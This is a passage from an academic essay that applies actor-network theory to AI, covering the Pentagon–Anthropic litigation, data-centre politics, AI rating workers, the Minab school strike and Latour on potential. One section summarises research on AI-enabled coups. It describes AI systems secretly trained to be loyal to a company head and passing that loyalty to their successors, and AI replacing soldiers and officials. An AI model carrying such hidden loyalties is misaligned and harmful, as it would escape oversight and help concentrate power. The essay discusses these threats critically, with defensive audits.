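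Some of this is easy to trace. Altman's testimony is public, and anyone can compare funding proposals from before and after 2023. The larger claim is harder to test. If critics strengthen the Project of AI both by attacking a biased algorithm and by helping to fix it, it's difficult to say what evidence would count against the claim. Someone would have to show that attention to chatbots took attention away from finance. It might have done the opposite, since plenty of people first became interested in who owns data centres after using a chatbot.

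Vertesi and colleagues also go too far in dismissing what AI can do. They write that the lasting effects will come from the networks behind it, not from the abilities of "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". But control over AI matters more if AI is capable, so anyone assessing how concentrated that control is also has to ask how capable AI is, which is the question they call a decoy.

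As evidence about ANT, the article supports its critics more than its defenders. Vertesi and colleagues describe chips, data centres and code as obligatory passage points, which shows a reader where to look, but they draw on Castells and economic sociology to explain why incumbents benefit from uncertainty. They also say that removing one node from the network does not stop the flow of power, which is close to the structural critics' claim about positions. Without the borrowed theories, they could still have drawn the supply chain, but they would have had less reason to expect a new AI company to end up depending on Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Still, the article successfully combines these theories with tracing.

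### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He also said that if Anthropic didn't give way within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make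 it supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Two courts have since disagreed, under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court in Washington, which was considering a second designation, that the two designations were separate actions. On 25 September that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

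According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

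Tracing shows how Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon worked, which is easy to miss in the argument about who should control military AI. The California court found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. In terms of Latour's hotel, Anthropic had put up a sign asking guests to return their keys, and the government responded as though Anthropic had attached a weight to each key. Tracing also shows that the government still needed the company it was expelling. It kept negotiating after the ban, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

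The replacement test gives a clear result. If another vendor accepts "all lawful uses", the two restrictions disappear along with Anthropic's veto, but the Pentagon keeps its advantage because it is a large customer with several suppliers. The California court said that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI vendor, so Anthropic could win every appeal and still not get its restrictions back. An analyst would have reached this result quickly by asking Klein and Kleinman's question about how many suppliers a buyer has.

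The case fits less well with the idea that governments anticipate investors' wishes. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and its backers include two of the largest companies in the world. But Lindblom was writing about investment in general, and a government can safely punish one company if its rivals will take over the work. In April the Washington court called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

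### Chinese models in American companies

A company can also escape an AI lab's control by downloading a model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can run a copy. Some American companies have chosen Chinese models of this kind. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap.

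Once a company has its own copy of a model, the developer can't raise the price or withdraw it, so an ANT researcher would notice that a passage point has gone. If the company replaces a model it rented from OpenAI with a downloaded one, most of OpenAI's advantage disappears instead of passing to the downloaded model's developer. So the structural critics' prediction that the advantage will outlast its holder fails for the labs.

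A downloaded model still has to run on chips, and many companies rent those from cloud providers. Vertesi and colleagues observe that new entrants to the AI market still add to the profits of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that industry leaders can use open models themselves. A company that runs a small model on its own servers doesn't need a cloud provider, but it still had to buy the servers.

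The Chinese developer also keeps some influence. It cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but it decided what the model learned, and the model becomes harder to remove as people build more products on it. If Congress barred Chinese models from federal contract work, contractors would face a government restriction on using them, even though they no longer needed a lab's permission.

### A seizure of control that has left no trace

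In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider a form of concentrated control that nobody is known to have attempted. They begin with a point that Law could have made, that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, the dictator would no longer need their cooperation.

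They describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him rather than the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him, and those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which might end up controlling military equipment. Or a small group could keep sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking.

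This undermines much of the political hope that Law and Latour drew from clerks and guards who can change sides. The nurse who filled in her forms for fear of dismissal could hope that the manager would one day refuse to sign her dismissal letter. An AI manager built to sign every letter would remove that hope, even though it would be exactly the kind of added link that ANT is good at describing.

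An analyst following Latour's rule about traces could not say that any AI system now has a secret loyalty, and rightly so, because there is no evidence of one. But a well-made secret loyalty would leave no evidence until somebody used it, so the lack of a trace is not very reassuring. An analyst can still trace who is able to alter a training run and who would notice. A structural critic would add that the danger comes with the job of running a leading lab, whoever holds it. The analyst can use the replacement test here as a thought experiment, imagining an ambitious chief executive in place of a scrupulous one and asking who in the company could stop him.

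Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, protecting the training process from tampering, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. Audits would help partly by creating records that don't exist yet. If a lab had to log every change to its training data and let outsiders read the log, a later investigator could at least trace who made the changes.

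## People affected by AI who have no part in shaping it

A log of changes to training data could help an investigator find an engineer who tampered with a model. The contractors who wrote and graded much of that data probably wouldn't be named in the log, and the people who live beside the data centre wouldn't appear in it at all. Langdon Winner thought constructivists overlooked such people because they took no part in arguments about design. Whether ANT overlooks them too depends on why they are missing.

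Some people help to make an AI system but get no credit, such as the workers who grade a chatbot's answers. Others are affected by a system, or even killed because of it, without being consulted. They include residents near data centres and people whom armed forces use AI to select as targets. People not yet born can't speak for themselves, although decisions about AI may affect them for decades.

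### An allergy to onions

The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star took up the problem of missing people in *Power, technology and the phenomenology of conventions* (1991), a chapter in the collection that Law edited. She couldn't eat raw or lightly cooked onions. One day, when she was late for a meeting, she ordered a hamburger without onions at a McDonald's. Her order took forty-five minutes, while the staff quickly served everyone around her. Some months later she tried again at another branch, and her friends had finished eating before her food came. After that she ordered what everyone else ordered and scraped the onions off with an extra plastic knife.

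An ANT study of McDonald's would explain how the company recruited suppliers, franchisees and millions of customers into a very stable network. Star, who is allergic to onions, accepts all that but objects that "a stabilized network is only stable for some". The restaurant was a source of trouble for her because dealing with its standards took her time and attention. She doesn't think McDonald's should have reorganised itself around her allergy. The company added salad bars once enough dieters wanted them, but too few people are allergic to onions to prompt a similar change, and somebody will still not fit however many options it adds.

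Star also criticises how ANT researchers choose whom to follow. Latour portrays Pasteur as a kind of executive who presents himself differently to farmers and to public health officials, and links them together. Star points out that this account credits him with work that secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians did. She calls this labour *invisible work*. Scraping off onions is another example. Latour wrote that his automatic door closer works well if one sets aside maintenance and "the few sectors of population that are discriminated against". Star saw no analytic reason to set them aside, and preferred to begin by asking who benefits.

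Star's plastic knife should worry a tracing researcher most, because she left less evidence of her problem as she got better at coping with it. When she asked for a hamburger without onions, she held up the kitchen, and somebody studying the restaurant could have noticed. Once she began scraping the onions off with the knife, the till recorded an ordinary sale and she appeared to be a satisfied customer.

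Jan, a student in her feminist theory class, had a similar experience with much more at stake. Jan was considering a sex change and enjoyed being neither clearly a man nor clearly a woman. The clinic wanted Jan to dress as a conventional woman to show that the wish for surgery was serious. Its files would then describe a conventional woman and leave out Jan's own experience.

A researcher could still have found Star by watching people eat instead of following the company. But Star was her own informant and knew what was making her ill, while many people harmed by a technology don't know what is harming them.

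### Causes that nobody has recorded

People who live with pollution often have to guess at its cause. Andrew Barry's *What Is an Environmental Problem?* (2020) describes their reasoning as *abduction*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for going from a surprising fact to a possible cause that would explain it. Someone whose well water turns cloudy may suspect a factory upstream. She may be wrong, and when she first suspects the factory, no trace connects it to her water.

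Barry objects that ANT's reliance on recorded traces has made its users sceptical of anything unrecorded, which limits the problems they can study and the voices they hear. A worry that nobody has yet managed to document may never be researched. He does not, however, want ANT to stop insisting on evidence.

A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what he means. Elon Musk's company xAI powered its Colossus data centre there partly with gas turbines, and neighbours suspected the turbines were making their air worse. In spring 2025 the city's mayor said that only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, then had a thermal camera flown over the site and reported that 33 were giving off heat. A researcher who relied on official statements would have recorded 15, and the better evidence existed because somebody was suspicious and paid for a flight.

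The thermal images did not show that the turbines had made anyone ill, and that part of Memphis had other sources of pollution. So an analyst who agrees with Barry has to investigate a suspicion for some time without believing it, which is harder than dismissing it or campaigning on it. Latour's rule about traces would allow this, but a researcher with a deadline will tend to study what is already documented.

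Later ANT scholars have tried to study a wider range of subjects. *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020), edited by Blok, Farías and Celia Roberts, includes chapters on race, disability activism and health care in poorer countries. In another chapter, Kregg Hetherington asks how ANT can trace slow environmental harms as they become political disruptions. Barry's objection is strongest for the years before the disruption.

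### The workers who grade the answers

Google's Gemini depends partly on people who check what it writes, many of whom worked for a contractor called GlobalLogic. Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (September 2025) that they had to grade answers under tight deadlines, sometimes on medical questions far outside their expertise. Google told her that the ratings were one of many pieces of information it used to measure its systems and did not directly affect its models. The same month, she reported in WIRED that more than 200 of these workers had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

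An ANT researcher could find the graders by asking how a model that only continues text became one that answers politely. The engineers would probably say "human feedback". That phrase is a black box, which she could open by asking who supplied the feedback and who paid them. She would then follow the invoices to GlobalLogic and from there to the workers.

Google's account would not lead her there, because it suggests that the graders make little difference. But if Google stopped collecting ratings, it would know less about which versions of Gemini gave bad answers, and would presumably make different choices about what to fix. The graders are therefore actors by Latour's test.

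Confidentiality agreements are a bigger obstacle. When the human rights organisation Equidem investigated data labelling and content moderation for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), most of the workers it approached in Colombia and Kenya declined to talk, mainly because they feared breaking such agreements. Those refusals are also a trace, and a researcher could count them to learn something about the industry that willing interviewees couldn't reveal.

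ANT copes fairly well with people who act without credit, since they leave traces at every step, and Winner's complaint about missing groups is weakest here. But finding the graders is easier than telling the story from their side. Star remarks that researchers know how to describe a project from the scientist's point of view, but know less about describing it from the technician's, and still less from the janitor's. A study might name GlobalLogic, count its staff and explain how the ratings contributed to Gemini, but it would still be a study of how Google built Gemini. A grader might care more about how she was supposed to handle a question about cancer drugs with a few minutes left on the timer.

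### Neighbours who got a vote

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

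By then any researcher could have found these people, because campaigns leave petitions, leaflets and vote totals behind. Before the neighbours organised, she could have found them by tracing a training run back to the utility that supplies its electricity, then asking who else pays that utility and whose water comes from the same source as the data centre's. She might not have found them by following the developer's talks with local officials, particularly if the talks were confidential and nobody in the room had a reason to mention the neighbours.

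The votes also reveal only some of the affected people. A family just outside the town boundary may breathe the same air but have no vote, and in many places residents cannot force a vote. If a town held no vote, its residents may be happy with the tax revenue, or nobody may have had the time to collect signatures. To find out which, a researcher would need a comparison like Crenson's, between towns with similar data centres.

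The voters won a say only over buildings. A town that keeps a data centre out has no more influence than before over the models companies train elsewhere, including any that affect its residents' jobs. The developer may also move the project to a place where people are less organised, and the neighbours there will be as hard to find as the first ones were.

### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

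The public record doesn't establish how much AI contributed to the deaths at the school, including whether software proposed the target or whether a person checked it properly. Press reports citing American officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, despite the ban President Trump had announced the day before the war began. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

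A researcher following Maven in the weeks before the war would have met engineers, intelligence analysts and officers, and perhaps seen lists of coordinates. If the school's location was on one of those lists, the building was already in the network and had left a trace. But if the reports about outdated intelligence are right, the information about the site was wrong, and a researcher who relied on it would have repeated the mistake. She would not have found the pupils by following the chain from the contractor to the commander.

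A recent local map or a teacher in Minab could have identified the school. American forces keep lists of places they are not supposed to hit, such as schools and hospitals. Someone who started tracing the network from the school could ask whether it was on such a list, who was responsible for updating the list, and whether anyone outside the armed forces could correct it. These are ordinary questions, but they don't occur to a person who starts with the software.

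American voters could organise against a data centre because they had heard about it, but the families in Minab had no way of knowing what information any file contained about the school. The outside world learned of them only after the strike, partly because it killed so many children at once. If a mistaken strike had killed three people on a remote road, reporters might never have gone there, and the military might have recorded the deaths only as a successful attack.

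### What every description leaves out

ANT's defenders answer complaints about missing people by arguing that no description can include everyone. Law develops this argument in *After Method* (2004), a book about social science research. He divides what a description deals with into three parts. *Presence* is what the description contains. *Manifest absence* is what it openly refers to but does not contain. *Otherness* is what it depends on but does not acknowledge, because it is "hidden, repressed or uninteresting".

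When a grader scores a chatbot's answer, the score is present in Google's data and the answer it refers to is manifestly absent. The time left on the grader's timer belongs to Otherness, because it may have affected the score, but nobody reading the score can see it.

In *Making a Mess with Method*, Law argues that researchers cannot avoid excluding some things, but are at fault when they deny having done so. He and his colleague Vicky Singleton had tried to map how hospitals and other services treated alcoholic liver disease, but their interviewees kept talking about other things. At first they thought they were doing shoddy research. Later they decided that what they were studying had no clear edges, and that a tidy map would have hidden this.

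So critics can't reasonably demand a complete account, and Winner's own histories also leave people out. But the argument doesn't distinguish important omissions from trivial ones. A target list leaves out both the colour of a school's front door and the children inside, but only the omission of the children matters. Law also says that nobody can list what belongs to Otherness, because listing something makes it present. An analyst who agrees with him could end every study by admitting that she has probably missed people, without ever identifying any of them.

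He does offer one practical suggestion, almost in passing. A researcher can look at someone else's way of working and notice what it leaves out. If she compared a school's class register with a target list, she would see who was missing from the list. But she would still need a reason to look for the register, and Star's question about who benefits and who is harmed is more likely to give her one.

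### Who files the appeal

Latour's *Politics of Nature* (English translation 2004) proposes a procedure for dealing with exclusion. He wants to replace the division between facts and values with two powers, which Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature* quotes him as calling "the power to take into account and the power to put in order". Under the first, a society has to remain perplexed by new claims on it, whether from a virus or a group of workers, and has to consult those concerned. Under the second, it ranks these newcomers against everything it already supports, then treats the result as settled.

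In Latour's account, a society excludes some candidates for membership. About eight thousand people a year were dying on French roads when he wrote, and he thought that a country that keeps its fast cars has in effect decided not to keep those people. He wanted the country to admit this openly. The excluded could then appeal, and the society would have to consider them again in the next round.

This procedure is a more serious answer to Winner than anything in Latour's column about the bridges. *Composing the Cosmos with Bruno Latour*, an anthropologist's essay, treats the book as a method for adding new actors to a common world. It argues that institutions should keep redressing "the violence of constitutive exclusion". The procedure at least requires the powerful to record whom they have decided to exclude.

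But somebody has to bring the appeal. *Outline of a Parliament of Things* (Latour, 2018) describes an assembly of spokespersons for people and things, which Latour says would only make official what already exists unofficially. Google's graders could bring an appeal, since some of them had tried to organise, and so could the neighbours who campaigned against data centres. The children in Minab had no spokesperson and didn't know there was anything to appeal against.

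Latour partly anticipates this difficulty. In *Politics of Nature* he gives moralists the job of continually looking for those the collective has left out, but he says much less about where to look. A moralist who followed Palantir's engineers would end up with the same list of coordinates as the researcher did. Winner's citizens' councils wouldn't have helped either, because their members would be drawn at random from American congressional districts, which excludes Iranian schoolgirls.

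France could predict roughly how many people would die on its roads without knowing who they would be. An army that uses software to find targets could likewise estimate how often it will hit the wrong building, and publish the figure. This might help lawyers or aid organisations object before a strike on behalf of people whom nobody can yet name. They would have to trust the army's estimate, which is a lot to ask.

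### Speaking for people who are not yet born

In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three gas-fired power stations to supply a large data centre that Meta was building in the north-east of the state. Meta's contract to buy the power lasts 15 years, but such stations can run for 30 years or more. Environmental and consumer groups asked who would pay for them after the contract ended. Some of those paying may be customers who had not been born when the commission voted, and who will also live with whatever warming the gas has caused.

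These people can't leave a trace, but a researcher can still identify them as a group by comparing two numbers in the documents, the length of the contract and the working life of the power stations. The gap between them is a period of years, and the group is whoever will be living in Louisiana then. Interviewing people who attended the hearings would lead her to this group only if someone there had already made the comparison.

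The harder question is who may speak for them. *Can technologies represent their publics?* (Brown, 2007) distinguishes between a *delegate*, who passes on wishes that people have expressed, and a *trustee*, who uses her own judgement about what is good for them. People who don't exist yet have expressed no wishes, so they can't have a delegate. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who is closer to a trustee. The commissioner reviews the decisions of public bodies and can advise them but mostly can't compel them.

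Brown himself leans towards trustees, as long as they have formal authority, listen to ordinary citizens and remain accountable to the public. But he notes that accountability mostly works after the technology exists, when early choices have already narrowed the later ones. The delay is much longer for future generations, because a commissioner who misjudges what people will want in 2060 will have left office long before those people can object.

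Callon's three researchers found out within a few years that they had spoken wrongly for the scallops and the fishermen. People not yet born can't contradict someone who claims to speak for them, so we have to check the claim by other means, such as asking what the speaker would gain from being believed.

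## Whether the theory can speak of what has not happened

The Louisianans of 2060 are absent only for now, but the critics' third objection to ANT concerns things that may never exist. Saying that a dam could burst attributes to it something it isn't doing. Latour distrusted this way of talking for both philosophical and practical reasons.

### Possibilities that somebody has to pay for

Latour traced his philosophy to the winter of 1972, when he was a young teacher driving from Dijon to Gray and had to pull over after what he called an overdose of reductionism. He was tired of people who explained everything by one favourite thing, and he kept telling himself that nothing can be reduced to anything else. Latour (1988) developed this idea in *Irreductions*, a short treatise that forms the second part of *The Pasteurization of France*, his study of Louis Pasteur. John Law translated the treatise,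 which first appeared in French in 1984.

If nothing reduces to anything else, an acorn does not already contain an oak. Latour jokes that we might as well say the starter contains the dessert. He denies that things have unrealised potential. An actant is what it does now with its current allies, and if it does more later, that is because it has found new ones. To become an oak, the acorn still needs soil, rain and several years without being eaten.

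He says that people have to manufacture possibilities, which is "as costly, local, and down to earth as making special steels or lasers", and that possibilities are "bought and sold like anything else". He doesn't call them unreal. Suppose an engineer says that a railway tunnel under a certain mountain is possible. On his account, this is only talk until someone drills. Once she has rock samples, a geologist's report and a letter from a bank, the possibility exists and she can sell it. People in the next valley couldn't afford to drill, so they have no such possibility to sell, although their rock may be just as good.

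Latour also objects on moral grounds to saying that one actor potentially contained everything that followed, because he thinks this reduces the others to followers and details. For example, a company's founder gets the credit for work that hundreds of people did later. Latour objected to explaining events by somebody's power for much the same reason.

The American philosopher Graham Harman, in *The importance of Bruno Latour for philosophy* (2007), compares talk of potential to Whig history, which presents the past as progress towards the present. Both let a writer skip the uncertain stages between the start and the outcome. In a later book on Latour, Harman gives the example of the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer had to bring together uranium, metallurgists, security guards and loyalty oaths, and the bomb did not already exist as a potential in any of them, or in him.

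This is a good argument against hindsight. It has less force against someone who says that a dam could burst, because she doesn't know the outcome and isn't giving anyone credit for it.

### The builder at lunch

Harman calls Latour's position *actualism*, the view that only what is now acting is real, so nothing has unused potential. He compares it with the view of the Megarians, an ancient Greek school. Aristotle reports in *Metaphysics* that they thought a thing can act only when it is acting, so a man who isn't building a house can't build one.

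Aristotle starts from the premise that being a builder means being able to build. On the Megarian view, then, a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools. But building is a skill, which people gain only by learning and lose only through some cause, such as forgetting or illness. A builder who stops for lunch at noon has neither forgotten anything nor fallen ill, and at one o'clock he is laying bricks again. The Megarians have to say that he lost his skill at noon and regained it an hour later without any lessons, and they can't explain how.

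Aristotle finds other absurdities in the Megarian view. Most of us would go blind several times a day, whenever we shut our eyes. Honey would not be sweet unless someone was tasting it. Worst of all, a man who is sitting down would be unable to stand, and since what is unable to happen never will, he would sit forever. Aristotle concludes that the Megarian view rules out change. The philosopher Hikmet Unlu, drawing on Martin Heidegger, says that the Megarians think a capacity is present only while somebody is exercising it, whereas Aristotle thinks it is enough that somebody has it.

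Harman thinks Latour would cheerfully accept the consequence about honey. The sitting man gets up with the help of nerves, muscles and a hard floor, so Latour would see no need for a hidden power of standing. Harman gives a similar reply about the builder, whose ability would lie in a series of links to other actors rather than in something stored inside him.

This reply is strong, because a builder without bricks, scaffolding or a client can't build a house, however well he learned his trade. But Harman adds that these links vanish when the builder rests, and then Aristotle can ask his question again. Only some of them vanish. At lunch the builder isn't holding a trowel, but he still has trained hands, a van full of tools and a signed contract. Latour could use these to explain why the builder resumes work after lunch. This would explain an ability by things that aren't building anything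 at that moment, which is most of what Aristotle wanted.

### Twenty thousand safe blasts

A danger that nothing has yet triggered is like the builder at lunch, except that nobody has ever seen him work. In 1921 the chemical company BASF stored about 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser, a mixture of ammonium sulphate and ammonium nitrate, in a silo at Oppau in Germany. The mixture tended to harden, so workers loosened it with small charges of dynamite. By a common estimate, they had done this about 20,000 times without an accident. On 21 September the fertiliser exploded and killed more than 500 people. BASF had recently changed how it dried the product, and the drier fertiliser was probably easier to detonate.

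Latour's approach explains much about the disaster. Someone who blamed it on the properties of ammonium nitrate would have trouble explaining the earlier blasts. An ANT historian would ask what had joined the network since then and would soon find the new drying process.

The approach does worse on the evening of 20 September, when the drier fertiliser was already in the silo but the workers had not yet fired the fatal charge. Anyone who called the silo dangerous that evening would have been right. Yet a strict actualist has to say that the fertiliser could not explode then and became able to overnight, much as the Megarian builder regains his skill at one o'clock. The reply about links doesn't help, because that charge and that fertiliser had not yet come into contact.

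Harman's solution is to keep actualism but deny that a thing is nothing more than its present relations. If he gave up his professorship in Cairo to become a carpenter in Iowa, he says, the person who picked up the hammer would be Harman, not Harman-the-professor-in-Cairo. So he must be more than his current relations. Harman finds a hint of this in *Irreductions*, where Latour writes that the members of an alliance carry on with plots of their own.

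On this view the fertiliser's dryness was fully actual on 20 September, even though it had not yet affected any explosion. That seems right, and we can accept it without supposing that the explosion already existed in the silo in some hidden form. But someone still has to say what dry fertiliser *would* do if a charge went off inside it. Harman, who dislikes the idea of potential almost as much as Latour does, says little about how anyone could know this.

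### Everything between the lines

By 2005 Latour was using words he had once rejected. Near the end of *Reassembling the Social*, he points out that a net is mostly empty space and calls what lies between its threads *plasma*, meaning everything that nobody has yet connected, measured or recruited. If the social world that researchers have traced were the size of the London Underground, plasma would be the rest of London, including the cats and the weather.

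Latour uses plasma to explain sudden reversals, such as a fierce army disappearing in a week, the Soviet empire vanishing in a few months, or a stale academic musician starting to write daring rhythms. He thinks the visible structure in each case had always depended on many things nobody had taken into account. He calls these things a "reserve" and asks how political action would be possible without "potentials lying in wait".

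An earlier footnote in the same book suggests that Latour had not simply changed his mind. In it he borrows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's distinction between the potential and the *virtual*. A potential is a finished outcome that lacks only existence, like a house that has been fully drawn but not built. Something virtual takes shape only as it becomes actual, and may surprise everyone involved. Latour sides with the virtual. He accepts an open future and objects to the idea that outcomes are settled in advance.

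It is less clear that plasma includes things that never happened. Most of what Latour puts in it already exists, such as London's cats, whether or not a sociologist has counted them. An uprising that never took place doesn't exist in the same way, although the people who might have joined it do. Plasma therefore contains the ingredients for what could happen, and Latour can appeal to it without admitting that anything non-actual is real.

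Plasma also doesn't help anyone tell a likely outcome from an unlikely one. In 1985 the Soviet Union and Switzerland were both surrounded by it. If plasma explains why the Soviet Union collapsed, it should also help explain why Switzerland survived, but Latour offers no way of telling the two cases apart beforehand. Harman welcomes plasma as an admission that actors are more than their alliances, but he sees no reason why everything outside the networks should be formless. The fertiliser at Oppau, for example, had a definite moisture content before anyone connected it with an explosion.

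So plasma mostly marks where description stops, with a warning to expect surprises from beyond that point. Latour's motto for sociologists is "don't fill in the blanks", which is good advice for someone tempted to use "society" to explain what they haven't described. But a foreman deciding whether to set off another explosive charge has to fill in the blanks somehow, even if he only assumes that today will be like yesterday.

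### Outcomes that exist in people's minds

*Unfolding the Social*, a 2011 article, argues that ANT needs "virtual theory". Latour tells researchers to give up theory and keep describing, but the article says he relies in practice on common-sense explanations and a constructivist theory of his own. It adds that his commitments make it hard to see how people use things and symbols in ways that go beyond their empirical existence. Its example is morality, and it coins the term *quasi-actant* to describe how morality works in social life. The article is sympathetic to ANT, which it calls one of the most promising attempts to revive sociology.

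Suppose a customer drops a twenty-euro note in a shop, and the shopkeeper runs after her to return it. A researcher watching them can record the note and the running, but not the theft that didn't happen. Yet the shopkeeper's behaviour makes little sense unless he thought that he could keep the money but shouldn't.

Fear works in a similar way. The tenants who never asked for lower rents were afraid of evictions that the landlord had not carried out and perhaps never would. Those evictions affected what the tenants did because the tenants had them in mind.

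ANT can handle events that have not happened better than the article's diagnosis might suggest. A feared eviction passes Latour's test for an actant if it changes what somebody does, and a researcher can ask the tenants about it. Insurance policies and evacuation plans are also traces of events that have not occurred. But these traces lead a researcher only to outcomes that somebody has already imagined. The men at Oppau almost certainly did not foresee the explosion, or they would not have fired the charge.

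### A train that never ran

The best answer to the charge that ANT can't study what never came about is Latour's book on Aramis, an automated transport system planned for Paris. Electronics would have kept small driverless cars a short distance apart, so that they could run as a train without physical couplings. At a junction, some cars would have separated from the train so that passengers could reach their destinations without changing. Engineers began work on Aramis around 1970, built prototypes, and were still working on it when the project ended in 1987.

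Latour tells the story partly as a detective novel in which a sociologist and a young engineer try to find out who killed Aramis. They interview everyone and can't identify a murderer. Latour concludes that Aramis died because its supporters stopped reworking it. They kept the original idea almost intact for years while the budgets and politics around it changed. Meanwhile, Matra, the company developing Aramis, had opened a simpler driverless metro in Lille.

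Latour's *Aramis* shows that actor-network theory can describe failure as well as success. But although the Aramis transport system never existed, the project to build it lasted nearly two decades and left prototypes, contracts, reports and many engineers who were willing to talk.

A transport system that no engineer ever proposed leaves no records. Two fishing boats that pass a few metres apart in fog also leave none if neither crew notices. A historian who collected ANT's studies of failure would therefore have a sample of projects that got far enough to produce records.

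Latour's explanation of why Aramis failed is persuasive, but it also depends on more than the files. He claims that the project failed because nobody reworked it, which implies that it might have succeeded if somebody had, and no document can record that. The metro in Lille offers some support for this, as East Chicago did for Crenson, though Lille's system was simpler and may have succeeded for other reasons.

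Latour allows for this in *Reassembling the Social*, where he lists ways of making objects visible again. One is to wait for an accident. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, he says, the most complicated instrument people had ever assembled turned into a rain of debris, and everyone could see how much had gone into keeping it whole. Accidents help investigators in this way, but only after the harm is done. If nothing else works, he recommends thought experiments and counterfactual history, the study of how events would have gone if something had been different. He uses these mainly to make existing objects look less inevitable, and he doesn't explain how to tell a good counterfactual from a bad one.

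### A rule about evidence

The French philosopher Patrice Maniglier, in *A metaphysical turn?*, thinks Harman has turned Latour's working concepts into a general picture of what exists. Maniglier sees Latour's metaphysics as a tool for empirical research, and the network in Latour's later work as only one "mode of existence" among several. Latour himself described ANT as "more a method" than an alternative social theory. But he also told Harman in 2005 that any argument about his philosophy had to start with *Irreductions*, though he admitted he wasn't sure how much of it he still believed.

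Whatever Latour believed, his followers can accept his rule about traces without accepting actualism. Actualism is a claim about reality, whereas the rule only governs what a researcher may report. Similarly, a judge who acquits for lack of evidence need not think the defendant is innocent. Latour blurs this difference when he writes that whatever leaves no trace "is not an agency", instead of saying that nobody is yet entitled to report it as one.

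The same blurring affects Latour's account of microbes. He suggested that it became true only after Pasteur's work in 1864 that microbes had been there all along, as if they had no past until Pasteur found them. Harman generally admires Latour but thinks this goes too far, because something was already spoiling wine and killing sheep in the 1850s. Someone who treats the rule about traces purely as a rule about evidence can agree with Harman. Nobody in 1850 had good grounds for blaming microbes, but Pasteur's later work gave people grounds to blame them for what had happened then.

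On this reading, ANT allows a researcher to say that the silo at Oppau might explode. She would still need traces, but these would be of the fertiliser's present condition, which somebody could have measured, and of what had happened when similar material was exposed to explosives elsewhere. Earlier tests had suggested that the mixture was safe, but a researcher trained by Latour might have asked whether the fertiliser in those tests was the same actor as the fertiliser in the silo, and it probably wasn't.

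ANT loses very little in practice by adopting this looser rule, which keeps some of the discipline Latour wanted. Under the rule, anyone who claims that a silo could blow up has to say what about the silo makes this possible and what else would have to happen first. The rule helps much less when nobody has a comparable case to look at. Even a new test at Oppau might have misled the chemists, because a small sample of such a mixture can fail to detonate where a large heap would.

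## Judging the risk of an AI catastrophe without a precedent

BASF's chemists could have tested a bigger heap of fertiliser by trying to set it off in a field, but nobody can run a test like that for an AI catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently destroy its ability to shape its future. There is also no earlier case of such a catastrophe to study.

### What a clean record proves

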